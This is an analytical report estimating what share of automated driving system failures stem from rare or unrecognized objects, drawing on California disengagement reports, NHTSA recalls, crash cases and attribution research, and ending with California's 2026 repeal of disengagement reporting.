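# How often rare or unrecognized objects cause automated driving failures

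## What counts as a failure caused by a rare object

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task on a sustained basis. Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024) use the term for Levels 3 to 5 on the engineering society SAE's automation scale in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, a study for the US Department of Transportation. At Level 2, driver assistance, the system steers and controls speed while a human constantly supervises. Waymo's and Zoox's driverless taxis have an ADS, as do Avride's cars, which still have a trained person behind the wheel.

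Automated vehicles sometimes crash, stop in traffic lanes or drive where they should not. The cause can be a rare object, such as a hanging chain or a piece of fallen cargo. It can also be a wrong guess about another driver, a badly chosen path, or a failure to detect something ordinary, such as a parked truck. No public source directly measures the share of failures caused by rare objects. Estimating it requires deciding which events to count and when to attribute a failure to a rare object if several parts of the system went wrong together.

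### The stages of an ADS

Waymo (2020) reduced driving to four questions: "Where am I?", "What's around me?", "What will happen next?" and "What should I do?" The stages of an automated driving system follow roughly that order. The first stage is sensing, in which cameras record images, radar detects obstacles with radio waves, and lidar uses laser light to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. Localization finds the vehicle's own position, often by matching the lidar points to a detailed stored map (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing*). Perception finds nearby objects and assigns each a position, size and class, such as pedestrian or traffic cone. Prediction estimates where the moving objects will go next. Planning picks a path and speed that avoid the objects, and control turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

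Each stage uses the output of earlier ones, so a fault can first become visible several stages later. If perception labels a cyclist at the edge of the road as a fixed object, prediction assigns the cyclist no motion. Planning then draws a path around the cyclist's current position, and control follows that path exactly. A bystander would see reckless steering, but an engineer with the log would find that the wrong label led to a wrong prediction and an unsafe plan. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar sequence in the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona. Changes in the pedestrian's classification erased her tracking history, which made the prediction of her path inaccurate.

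*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes systems with separate stages as prone to compounding errors, and *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) adds that errors can start at any stage, including the sensors. In *MoDitector*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran Pylot, an open-source research ADS, in the driving simulator CARLA and used two existing tools to search for scenarios that end in a collision. With one tool, 47 of 98 collisions did not trace to a single faulty stage, typically because several stages had gone wrong before the collision. With the other tool, 190 of 265 did not.

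They also added noise to the output of one stage at a time in 100 runs that had gone normally. Moderate noise caused a failure in at most 17% of runs. Extreme noise caused failures in 19% of runs when added to perception, 45% when added to prediction, and 31% when added to planning. Many errors therefore do no harm. For example, missing a car far ahead matters only if that car affects the vehicle's own path. These percentages can't be assumed to hold on real roads, because the search tools look for crashes and the perception noise only shifted or resized the boxes around objects, without changing their class. But they are evidence against counting every perception error as the cause of whatever followed.

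The boundaries between stages are also partly a matter of convention. Tang and colleagues put prediction under planning, Wan and colleagues group it with perception and localization under sensing, and Khan and colleagues treat it as a separate category. The same wrong prediction about a pedestrian could therefore be counted as a planning, sensing or prediction failure, depending on the scheme.

The boundaries between modules are even less clear in newer designs. *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) compares the usual chain of modules with end-to-end driving, in which a single system replaces them. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model with a fast part, which fuses camera, lidar and radar data, and a slower vision-language model for rare or complicated scenes, such as a vehicle on fire. The fast part still breaks the scene into dozens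 of separate objects, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. But a diagram in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) shows that, later in the process, a single decoder produces both the predictions about other road users and the driving actions. "Prediction" and "planning" are still useful names for what such a system does, but they no longer refer to separate components.

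### Four cases that are easy to merge

Accounts of automated driving failures often do not distinguish between cases where the system missed a rare object, detected a rare object but misclassified it, missed an ordinary object in ordinary conditions, or met an unusual road situation made up of ordinary objects. These cases have different remedies, and they count differently toward the share of failures caused by rare objects.

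Heavy smoke could count as a rare object that driving software fails to detect, although it stretches the meaning of "object". In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), a defect report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Zoox wrote that software on 105 driverless taxis "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", particularly at active emergency scenes. Chains across a driveway are more clearly objects, but it is uncertain whether failures involving them were failures of detection. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, and does not specify whether the software failed to detect the barriers or to respond to them.

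On December 27, 2024, a Waymo taxi hit a sidewalk delivery robot at a Los Angeles intersection, an example of a rare object being detected but misclassified. TechCrunch's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024) describes a video of the collision. According to Gadget Review's *Waymo Robotaxi Collides with Delivery Robot in Los Angeles Intersection*, a secondhand account, the system detected the robot, classified it as an "inanimate object", and braked, but still hit it at 4 mph. It is unknown whether the car would have braked earlier if it had classified the robot correctly.

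Avride's cars have hit ordinary objects. KEDT's *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* (2026) lists a dumpster and the door of a parked truck. The Autopian's *This autonomous vehicle firm is being investigated for crashes with safety drivers* quotes preliminary NHTSA findings that include failures to slow for stopped vehicles in the lane ahead. These are the best public candidates for ordinary objects missed in ordinary conditions, but nobody has published the perception stage's output from those seconds. *Avride autonomous vehicle crashes investigated* quotes NHTSA's phrase "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence", which would fit a car that detected the dumpster but planned badly around it.

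An automated vehicle can hit an object that it has correctly recognized. In May 2024, a Waymo car struck a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley. According to the blog analysis *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024), the software had detected the pole and classified it correctly. A list of the objects that vehicles hit is therefore a poor guide to which objects their software failed to recognize.

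Freeway construction zones are an example of an unusual situation involving common objects. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in April 2026 in which the company's cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix, and events on May 18 in which seven cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. The system failed to act on what the signs and cones meant together. Waymo gave the cause as wrongly ranking other freeway hazards above the construction zone "and/or" failing to recognize the zone, so the failure may have been partly one of recognition, though of a scene rather than an object.

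Some events are hard to classify. In December 2023, two Waymo cars, minutes apart, hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix while a tow truck was pulling it backwards and at an angle. Waymo called the combination "exceptionally rare", though both trucks were ordinary. One analyst could count it as a rare form of vehicle, and therefore a rare object, while another could count it as an unusual situation. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes a wrong prediction of the pickup's motion. Existing classification schemes offer little help. Khan and colleagues summarize one with 16 types of faulty output, which has separate entries for a missed object, a wrong classification and a wrong trajectory, but none for rarity.

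### The share and its causal test

The share is a fraction:

share = (failures that correct recognition of a rare or unrecognized object would have prevented) ÷ (all failures counted)

An unrecognized object is one that the system detected but classified wrongly or not at all, and it need not be rare. Under a narrow definition, the numerator includes only failures caused by rare objects, whether the system missed or misclassified them. A broader definition adds failures caused by ordinary objects that the system misclassified. Both definitions exclude failures caused by ordinary objects that the system did not detect, or by unusual situations in which it recognized the objects.

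The numerator includes a failure only if recognizing the object in time would have prevented it, so the object's presence alone is not enough. In 2023, a Waymo car killed a small dog in San Francisco. *A Waymo driverless car hit and killed a 'small dog'* (Guzman, 2023) reports that the company's initial review found that the system had correctly identified the dog but could not avoid it. If that is right, better recognition would not have prevented the collision.

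In simulation, researchers can test whether a component caused a failure by changing its behavior and rerunning the scenario. Wan and colleagues replaced a suspect message between components with the output an ideal component would have produced, which the simulator can supply. They replaced the message instead of deleting it because the next component needs an input. If the failure disappears in the rerun, the component that sent the message was the cause. On a benchmark of real bugs from open-source systems, the method identified the right component every time. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) applies the same logic to planning by restarting the simulation one reaction time before the failure with a changed planner and checking whether the failure still occurs.

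*Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) removes whole objects from a simulated scene to measure how much each one affects the driving. This is a sensible way to find out which objects matter, but as a test for recognition failures it would count far too many collisions. Removing a chain from the road prevents every collision with it, including those in which the system had recognized the chain perfectly.

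A harder problem is that several causes can pass the test at once. For the Phoenix pole crash, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that all had to hold: the pole stood within the road boundaries with no hard edge on the map, perception gave it a low "damage score", it lay in the car's intended path, and nothing else nearby would have made the car keep away. According to Waymo, the defect does not arise if any one of these is missing. The crash can therefore be attributed to mapping, perception or planning, and if it is counted under each, the shares for all causes could add up to more than 100%.

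One option is to count only failures in which a single stage erred, as Wang and colleagues do, but this raises perception's share. With their first search tool, perception alone was at fault in 9 of all 98 collisions (9%), or 9 of the 51 that they could attribute to one stage (18%). With the second tool, the share rises from 2% to 8%. *ACAV* (2024), a method for analyzing crash recordings, instead treats the faulty event that lasted clearly longest as the main cause. This is convenient but would miss a brief misclassification with lasting effects.

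Diagnosis can also go wrong inside a single stage. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) notes that two different perception faults may trigger the same reliability test. All of these methods also need the system's internal messages, so someone who has only a one-paragraph narrative must answer the counterfactual question by judgment.

### The unit in the denominator

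The other half of the fraction depends on whether one counts disengagements (a test driver or the system switches automation off), crashes, stalls, traffic violations or recalled defects. The towed pickup accounts for two crashes and one recall. Waymo mentions no collision in its account of the construction zones, so those events would appear in a count of violations or recalls but not in a count of crashes. A crash count also includes events in which no stage failed. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces one from February 2026, in which a pickup ran into the back of an Avride car standing at a red light in Austin.

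A hypothetical example shows how much the choice can change the answer. A fleet has 100 incidents in a year, 40 crashes and 60 stalls, and its engineers trace them to ten distinct defects.

| What happened | Incidents | Rare object present? | Would recognition have prevented it? | Defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another driver hits the stopped car from behind | 16 crashes | No | No | 0 |
| Car recognizes an ordinary object but passes too close | 10 crashes | No | No | 2 |
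| Car wrongly predicts another driver's turn | 6 crashes | No | No | 1 |
| Car recognizes fallen cargo but passes too close | 2 crashes | Yes | No | 1 |
| Car fails to detect a chain or a projecting load | 6 crashes | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Car stops at a closed lane and does not continue | 56 stalls | No | No | 1 |
| Car stops for a harmless object that it cannot classify | 4 stalls | Yes | Yes | 3 |

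Rare objects account for 10 of the 100 incidents (10%), 6 of the 24 crashes in which the ADS failed (25%), and 5 of the 10 defects (50%). The crash figure excludes the 16 rear-end collisions. Rare objects' share of defects is the highest of the three because the rare objects here need separate repairs, while a single fault at closed lanes causes 56 stalls. If the causal test required only that a rare object be present, the two fallen-cargo crashes would also count, and the 25% would rise to 33%.

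### Where the evidence comes from

Every public source has its own unit of analysis, fixed in advance. Companies that test an ADS in California have had to send the state's Department of Motor Vehicles an annual list of disengagements, with a short description of each in the company's own words. NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes since 2021. In a recall filing, a manufacturer describes a safety defect, how it was discovered and the remedy. Crash investigations examine one event or a small group of events and sometimes use the vehicle's internal data, so they are the closest thing to a causal test outside a developer's own simulator. Records of stalls cover vehicles that stop in a live lane and do not continue unaided, whether or not anyone hits them. Developers' safety studies compare crash rates with those of human drivers; Tsui, for example,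 reports Waymo's reductions in airbag-deployment and injury crashes over more than 170 million miles by outcome, not by cause. Research on human crashes supplies a baseline, and some of it assigns causes case by case, as in the NHTSA sample of 1,183 crash reports from the early 1990s that Khan and colleagues use as a model for their own categories.

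## Causes given in California disengagement reports

Under reporting rules that California has since replaced, companies described the causes of disengagements to the Department of Motor Vehicles in a free-text field, with no list of causes to choose from. Some companies wrote a short phrase and others wrote several sentences. Every published tally of causes therefore depends on how the company worded each description and how a researcher later sorted it.

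Khan and colleagues produced the most detailed tally, using 8,216 disengagement reports for 2022 and 6,562 for 2023. The test driver took over in about 86% of these 14,778 cases, sometimes only out of caution.

### Sorting the 2022 and 2023 reports

Companies reuse their wording so heavily that the 14,778 reports contain only 542 different descriptions. Khan and colleagues read each description, assigned it one of seven categories and one of 38 narrower attributes, and counted how many reports used it. Each classification therefore determined the cause assigned to an average of 27 reports.

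Five of the categories are stages of an ADS: localization, perception, prediction, planning and control. A sixth, "system", covers hardware, software and performance problems. The seventh covers factors outside the ADS, namely illegal maneuvers by other vehicles, other poor behavior by road users, obstacles in the path, construction zones and unexpected road conditions. Khan and colleagues warn that the attributes mostly describe what the ADS did badly, because the descriptions seldom reveal a root cause.

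The analysis excluded 161 reports that gave no known cause or in which the driver had switched off the automated driving system by mistake, leaving 14,617 reports.

| Category | Reports, 2022 | Reports, 2023 | Both years | Share of reports | Share of distinct descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 1,534 | 1,980 | 3,514 | 24.0% | 10.9% |
| Planning | 2,345 | 546 | 2,891 | 19.8% | 23.4% |
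| System | 954 | 1,580 | 2,534 | 17.3% | 13.9% |
| Perception | 1,694 | 832 | 2,526 | 17.3% | 15.8% |
| Control | 588 | 1,096 | 1,684 | 11.5% | 20.8% |
| Localization | 894 | 372 | 1,266 | 8.7% | 3.8% |
| Outside factors | 142 | 60 | 202 | 1.4% | 11.4% |

The last column weights each of the 525 descriptions with a known cause equally, however many reports used it. Those shares follow from the yearly percentages that Khan and colleagues published. Their paper gives planning a 21% share, which matches its yearly category percentages, but its detailed counts add up to 19.8%. About 160 reports therefore seem to have moved out of planning in the detailed counts.

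Prediction failures all fall under one attribute, wrong estimates of what other road users will do, which makes it the most common of the 38 attributes. Inaccurate object detection is second at about 12%. Motion planning issues and hardware issues follow at 9% each, then failure to yield (8%), mapping discrepancies (7%), software issues (6%) and lane keeping (5%). None of the other 30 attributes reaches 3%.

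These shares can change a lot in a year. Failure to yield fell from 1,003 reports in 2022 to 73 in 2023, and inaccurate object detection fell from 1,351 to 333. Lane detection errors, a type of perception error, rose from 37 to 326. Real improvements may explain part of this, but Khan and colleagues also point to companies joining or leaving the program and to changes in the prompts companies gave drivers for describing disengagements.

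### Bounds on the share of rare objects

None of the 38 attributes separates rare objects from ordinary ones. The closest are "obstacle in path", an outside factor, and "inaccurate object detection", a perception attribute.

Outside factors, including obstacles in the path, account for 202 of the 14,617 reports (1.4%). No single outside factor exceeded 72 reports in 2022 or 27 in 2023, so obstacles can account for at most 99 reports (0.7%). Construction zones don't belong in a count of rare or unrecognized objects, since they are usually ordinary cones and signs in an unusual road situation. Some obstacle reports may not belong either, because a cautious test driver might take over for a ladder in the lane that the ADS had already recognized and would have avoided, so the strict lower bound is zero.

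Inaccurate object detection accounts for 1,684 reports, or 11.5% of the total. (Control has the same count by coincidence.) Khan and colleagues do not record which objects these were. Inaccurate detection of cars has a separate attribute, but the 1,684 reports could involve pedestrians, cyclists, cones or curbs. "Inaccurate" could mean that the ADS missed an object, put it in the wrong place, gave it the wrong class or detected something that was not there. The tally does not show how many of these reports involved a rare object. If one in ten did, that would be 168 reports, or 1.2% of the total. If half did, it would be 842, or 5.8%.

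Inaccurate object detection and the outside factors add up to 1,886 reports, or 12.9%. The share of failures that began with a rare object could be higher, because some may be in other categories. Each description gets one category even if several stages went wrong, so if a misclassified object leads to a wrong prediction, the event may count only under prediction. If one in ten of the 3,514 prediction reports began with an unrecognized object, the 12.9% would become 15.3%. Similarly, if a car makes no recognition error but can't find a path around a strange object, the event could appear under planning. The "software issue" category could include almost any cause.

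Some descriptions name several problems. Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, found eight combinations of causes in one large group of the 2023 reports, and six of the eight included a faulty motion plan. Other descriptions are too vague to sort by cause with any confidence, such as one Ward quotes that gives the root cause as "object, lane detection or other issue".

To get some idea of how reliable the sorting is, Khan and colleagues also had Gemini Pro, a large language model, sort the 2023 descriptions, using human-sorted descriptions from 2022 as examples. Its choices matched the human ones for 95% of reports, but for only 74% to 78% of distinct descriptions. The stock sentences that companies use hundreds of times are evidently easier to sort than the one-off sentences. The model's choices often differed from the human ones in separating planning and prediction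 from control or from other road users, which Khan and colleagues think could reflect inconsistent human sorting or overlapping categories. Rare objects probably appear mostly in the one-off sentences, where the sorting is least certain.

Outside factors make up 1.4% of reports but 11.4% of distinct descriptions. About 60 descriptions cover 202 reports, or between three and four reports each. Prediction has a similar number of descriptions, about 57, but they cover 3,514 reports, or roughly 62 each. Companies seem to reuse descriptions for common events and write new ones for unusual events. Counting distinct descriptions therefore makes unusual events look much more important than counting reports does.

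The 11.4% is still not an estimate of how many distinct defects involve outside factors, let alone rare objects, because two descriptions may refer to the same defect and companies differ in how much they vary their wording. Bosch first appeared in the 2023 data and wrote 137 of that year's 304 distinct descriptions, mostly about control. This is largely why control accounts for a fifth of the descriptions but only 11.5% of the reports.

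### Apple's weight in the totals

Apple filed 5,982 reports in 2022 and 3,194 in 2023, or 62% of the two-year total. Khan and colleagues give separate figures for Apple and four other companies:

| Company | Reports, 2022 | Reports, 2023 | Main causes, 2022 | Main causes, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 5,982 | 3,194 | Planning 32%, prediction 25%, perception 21%, localization 11% | Prediction 60%, system 21%, localization 9%, planning 8% |
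| aiMotive | 680 | 708 | Perception 41%, localization 30%, planning 18% | Perception 85%, planning 8% |
| Waymo | 163 | 212 | Control 54%, perception 45% | Control 51%, perception 25% |
| Motional | 135 | 593 | System 90% | System 95% |
| Zoox | 21 | 4 | Prediction 52%, outside factors 29% | Prediction 50%, outside factors 50% |

The finding that prediction is the leading cause of disengagements depends almost entirely on Apple's reports. Based on its percentages, Apple filed about 1,500 prediction reports in 2022 and 1,900 in 2023, around 97% of all the prediction reports in the study. The other companies together filed roughly 100, so without Apple, prediction's share of disengagements falls from 24% to about 2%.

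The result may even reflect the wording of a few stock descriptions, since Apple used only about ten each year. The share of Apple's reports attributed to planning fell abruptly from 32% to 8%, while the share attributed to prediction rose from 25% to 60%. Ward counted 1,926 reports from 2023 in which an incorrect prediction led to an unsatisfactory motion plan. That is almost exactly the number of prediction reports that the 60% implies, so one description may account for nearly all of them. Perhaps Apple fixed its planner and then struggled with prediction, but a change in the stock description would produce the same numbers.

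One company, aiMotive, similarly skews the 2023 perception figures. It filed 11% of all reports that year but 72% of the perception reports. About 600 of its reports, or 85%, concerned perception. Zoox's percentages are striking but represent very few events, with six reports attributed to outside factors in 2022 and two in 2023.

Small numbers are less likely to explain the difference between Waymo and Motional. Perception accounts for between a quarter and a half of Waymo's reports but at most a tenth of Motional's, because Motional attributed at least 90% to system problems. Some difference is expected, since the two companies use different hardware and software. But Baş Kaman and Yücel (2025), in *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety Through Chaid Modeling*, found that test drivers initiated all 728 of Motional's disengagements. If nearly all of them were hardware or software faults, the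 ADS would probably have detected at least some of them first. Motional may use "system" terms for problems that other companies describe as perception or planning.

Baş Kaman and Yücel also calculated how often each company's cars disengaged. In 2022, Apple reported 0.0478 disengagements per mile, or about one every 21 miles, while Waymo reported about one every 10,000 miles. Adding up the reports therefore gives the most weight to the companies whose cars disengaged most often. Apple and aiMotive dominate the total, so it is a poor guide to what goes wrong in a Waymo taxi.

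The mix of causes also depends on whether the driver or the ADS ended automated driving. Among 2,470 disengagements that the ADS initiated from 2021 to 2023, Baş Kaman and Yücel used text analysis to link 1,321 to hardware, 63 to perception and 10 to detecting a hazard. Object errors may be more common than the combined share for perception and hazard detection, under 3%, suggests. An ADS can detect that a sensor has stopped sending data, but when it misses an object it usually has no sign that anything is wrong, so the driver has to notice.

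A statistical model in *Safety testing for connected and automated vehicles* (Chakraborty and Khattak, 2024) fits this explanation. Across 5,259 disengagements, the ADS was 61 percentage points more likely to have initiated the disengagement when the cause was a hardware or software problem than when it was a control problem, and 11.5 points less likely when it was a perception problem. Drivers initiated 88% of the disengagements in that dataset, so information about why systems failed to recognize objects has to come mostly from what drivers and their companies wrote afterwards.

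### Earlier tallies, and triggers mistaken for causes

Researchers have sorted the California reports several times, using different categories and different sets of companies. Boggs, Arvin and Khattak (2020), in *Exploring the who, what, when, where, and why of automated vehicle disengagements*, began with all 159,840 disengagements from September 2014 to November 2018. They excluded about 147,000 reports from two companies that had labeled every human takeover "operator takeover" without giving a further cause. After other exclusions, 5,731 reports remained.

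Planning problems made up 35% of these, according to Khan and colleagues. Skokan and Mareček (2025) list the share as 34.95% in a table in *Could Disengagement Reports Indicate Evolution of Autonomous Vehicles?* In the text, they also attribute the 5,731 records to Khan and colleagues but give planning a share of 21%. This mixes up two studies, because the 21% belongs to the reports from 2022 and 2023.

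*Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance* (Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban, 2025) classifies 39,273 disengagements. Nearly half are from 2019, and most of the rest are from 2020 to 2022. "Operator takeover" was again the largest class, at 38.6%. The table below excludes it, which raises every other class's share.

| Study | Period | Reports with a stated cause | Perception | Planning | Environment, other road users or outside factors |
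|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boggs and colleagues | 2014–2018 | 5,731 | 21% | 35% | 12% |
| Kohanpour and colleagues | Mostly 2019–2022 | 24,118 | 16% | 28% | 26% |
| Khan and colleagues | 2022–2023 | 14,617 | 17% | 20% | 1% |

Perception's share of reported causes looks steady at 16% to 21%, but this may mean little because the share was 25% at one company and 85% at another in the same year. A few companies also dominate Kohanpour and colleagues' data, in which Toyota, Apple and Mercedes-Benz filed 61% of the reports.

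The last column varies far more, from 1% to 26%. The mix of companies may explain some of this, and so may the definition of the class. Boggs and colleagues included weather, poor lane markings, emergency vehicles, blocked lanes, construction, "road debris or rough surface" and other road users in general. Their class contains about 670 reports, and debris is not counted separately. Researchers can also classify the same event differently. If another car cuts in sharply and the ADS fails to predict it, they can correctly record the cause as either the other driver, who triggered the failure, or the prediction, which was how the ADS failed.

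When an automated car fails to detect a mattress on a freeway, the mattress is the trigger and the missed detection is a perception failure. A tally that allows one cause per report counts the event as either debris or perception. Readers can't recover the other cause, but they need both to work out the share of failures caused by rare objects.

*Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes faults, functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions in the 2021 reports, using terms from the international safety standard ISO 21448. A fault is something that breaks, such as software that locks up. A functional insufficiency is a limit in a sensor or algorithm that works as built but not well enough. A triggering condition is an outside circumstance that exposes the limit, such as glare or an unusual road user.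 In one of the paper's examples, which involves no fault or unusual object, the system correctly detects, recognizes and tracks a pedestrian as the car turns right but does not predict that the pedestrian will cross, and the driver takes over.

Of more than 2,500 disengagements, 69% came from insufficiencies and 14% from faults. Another 9% had no clear cause, and in the remaining 8% the ADS had correctly switched itself off without creating a hazard. Fu and colleagues divided the insufficiencies by the kind of wrong output: 50% were errors in the "world model" (the system's picture of its surroundings), 43% were errors in the motion plan, 6% were traffic rule errors, and 1% were errors about the conditions in which the ADS may operate. World model errors include missed, false and misclassified objects, but also wrong maps, wrong vehicle positions and wrong predictions of other road users'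 paths.

These figures imply that at most about 35% (half of 69%) of the 2021 disengagements came from known insufficiencies in the world model, and rare objects could account for only part of that. This bound is much looser than the 12.9% from 2022 and 2023 because it includes prediction and localization. Fu and colleagues did not classify triggering conditions, so their results can't be used to tighten it. They also watched more than ten hours of road-test videos and compared the real street with the car's display to find errors, such as a missing traffic light pole. This is a better way to find recognition errors than reading one-line descriptions. The videos showed a similar distribution across the four groups, but neither set of results separates rare objects from common ones.

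Ward derived categories from the text of the 2023 reports. He reduced 6,584 reports to 312 distinct descriptions, used a topic model to find groups of words that tend to occur together, and sorted the descriptions into eight clusters. The largest cluster, with 54% of the reports, ranged from hardware issues to incorrect maps, and Ward had to divide it further to find the 1,926 incorrect predictions. None of the eight clusters concerns debris or rare objects, but this is weak evidence of their absence because the method relies on recurring words. A couch, a loose tire and a fallen branch would each appear once, under different words, so each description would be sorted by the rest of its wording.

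Waymo's early reports come closest to listing rare objects as a cause. Skokan and Mareček tabulate the causes Waymo gave from 2016 to 2022. In 2016, road debris was a separate category and accounted for 2 of 124 disengagements, or 1.6%. Software accounted for 51, unwanted maneuvers for 30, perception for 20, reckless road users for 10, incorrect predictions for 6, construction zones and emergency vehicles for 2 each, and weather for 1. Debris that Waymo's cars failed to recognize might have been counted under perception instead. If all 20 perception cases involved debris or other rare objects, which is very unlikely, the share would be 22 of 124, or 18%.

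The table has no debris figures after 2016, presumably because later cases went under other causes or did not lead to a reported disengagement. Perception accounted for 258 of Waymo's 891 disengagements over the seven years, or 29%, but its yearly share was 16% in 2016, 48% in 2020, 20% in 2021 and 43% in 2022. The 2020 figure is 11 out of only 23 disengagements. Even within one company, a cause's share can halve because another cause becomes more common, as happened in 2021, when software issues surged to 135 of Waymo's 292 disengagements.

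Studies can also classify the same reported cause differently. In 2022, Waymo attributed 87 of its 164 disengagements (53%) to unwanted maneuvers. Khan and colleagues attribute 54% of Waymo's reports from that year to control, so they almost certainly included unwanted maneuvers in that category. Boggs and colleagues had listed them under planning. An unwanted maneuver could also begin with the car misclassifying an object, which neither label would show.

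All of these tallies end with the 2023 reports, even the one that Baş Kaman and Yücel published in December 2025. Skokan and Mareček count 2,819 automated vehicles operating in California between December 2023 and November 2024, but there appears to be no published analysis of why those vehicles disengaged, or of the 2025 reports.

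## Limits of disengagement reports and the rules that replaced them

Companies decided which disengagements to report for California's public file and how to describe them. Both decisions could change how often rare objects appeared to cause disengagements.

### From takeover to public report

The old rule covered only some takeovers. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for legislators, a deactivation counted if it followed a detected failure of the technology or if safe operation required the test driver to take immediate control. For a car with no driver, a deactivation counted if it was necessary for the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public.

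A driver who takes over does not find out what the car would have done, so someone at the company had to judge whether safety had "required" the takeover. Companies judged this differently. Fenwick (2020), an article from a law firm, notes that Toyota Research Institute described almost all its disengagements as "Safety Driver proactive disengagement", meaning any kind of disengagement. Even the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), in its *Final Statement of Reasons*, now describes its old rule more broadly than the rule's definition, claiming that companies had to report any deactivation, including precautionary or routine ones.

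Precautionary takeovers can make the share of disengagements attributed to rare objects too high or too low. If a company reports an early takeover for a mattress, it may be counting an event that the ADS would have handled, but if it leaves the takeover out, it may be omitting a real recognition failure.

Waymo simulated what the car would have done without each takeover and left out the harmless cases. In principle, this is close to the causal test that the share requires, because it removes takeovers near objects that the car would have handled. But it only works if the simulation contains the object. If engineers rebuild the scene from the car's own perception output, an object that the car never detected will be missing, and the simulated car will drive through the spot unharmed. The filter would then discard some of the failures that the share should count. Whether Waymo's simulations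 had this weakness is unclear. The DMV evidently disliked such filtering. A 2025 draft of its new rules, preserved in California DMV's *Express Terms*, required companies to report disengagements "irrespective of the results of simulations that predict the likelihood of crashes".

The rule then called for a free-text description of the cause in plain language. It listed circumstances to cover, such as weather, road surface, construction, emergencies and collisions, but not objects. The prompts that some companies gave test drivers could narrow the description further, since a driver choosing from a fixed set would have to report a mattress as whichever option was closest.

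The 14,778 reports contain only 542 distinct descriptions, which suggests that stock wording left out further detail. Fenwick found that "perception discrepancy" was the most common term but had no settled meaning. Several companies used it for failing to detect an object correctly, while Valeo called a similar error "false detection of object". The term could cover anything from a precautionary takeover to an extremely hazardous malfunction. When a company uses it for a failure to detect a mattress, the event is included in total disengagements but left out of any count of rare objects.

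A hypothetical fleet shows how much these steps can matter. Its test drivers take control 1,000 times in a year. The car would otherwise fail in 200 of these cases, 20 because it does not recognize a rare object and 180 for other reasons. In another 130 cases, the driver takes control near a rare object that the car would handle. The true share of failures caused by unrecognized rare objects is 20 out of 200, or 10%.

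| What the company reports | Reports | Reports that mention a rare object | Apparent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every takeover, with any rare object nearby | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |
| Only takeovers that prevented a failure | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| The same, but the simulation lacks 12 rare objects that the car never detected | 188 | 8 | 4% |
| The same, with 5 of the remaining 8 described as "perception discrepancy" | 188 | 3 | 2% |

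Companies also influenced the disengagement data through what they chose to test. Fenwick cites an example from the radio reporter Jack Stewart, in which a company tests a new and very buggy version of its software near its Californian headquarters while its commercial service runs smoothly in Arizona, where it does not have to file such reports. Ordinary bugs would then dominate the data and make rare objects look less important than they are in the commercial service. "Planned" disengagements have a similar effect, since some may have been deliberate tests of artificial malfunctions, which add to the total but are not failures in normal driving.

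### The last annual release and the repeal

The DMV published the last annual disengagement reports on February 20, 2026. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million* (2026) gives the test mileage from December 2024 through November 2025 and warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies. According to the California State Assembly paper, 4.192 million of the more than 9 million miles were driverless. Most recognition failures in the reports were probably recorded because a person behind the wheel noticed an object that the car had missed, and the driverless miles had no such person.

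The reports also excluded vehicles operating under a deployment permit, which a company needs to charge passengers for driverless rides. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, including 32.3 million with passengers. The Assembly paper does not separate testing miles from deployment miles, but most were presumably deployment. If so, the reports left out most of the driving by the state's largest driverless service, whose failures may well have a different mix of causes from those of cars still in testing.

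New California DMV rules ended disengagement reporting on April 28, 2026. The DMV said the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" and that the new measures would focus on reliability and safety-critical failures. Its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, from December 2025, credits the proposal to replace the reports to commenters, who argued that companies would otherwise spend time and money "overreporting" routine deactivations unrelated to safety.

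Companies had complained about the reports for years. Fenwick quotes one chief executive who called them "woefully inadequate" for judging whether a vehicle was ready for commercial use, and a tweet in which Waymo said the reports did not distinguish its performance from that of others. Their main argument was that a disengagement count means little unless one knows where and why the car was driving. Fenwick adds that the reports rewarded companies for driving easy routes and discouraged them from using simulation, because a company with few road miles looked unprepared.

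These are good arguments against ranking companies by disengagements, but weaker ones against recording their causes. A company that tests on difficult streets will have more disengagements than one that tests on empty roads, but a consistent record of what went wrong would still be useful.

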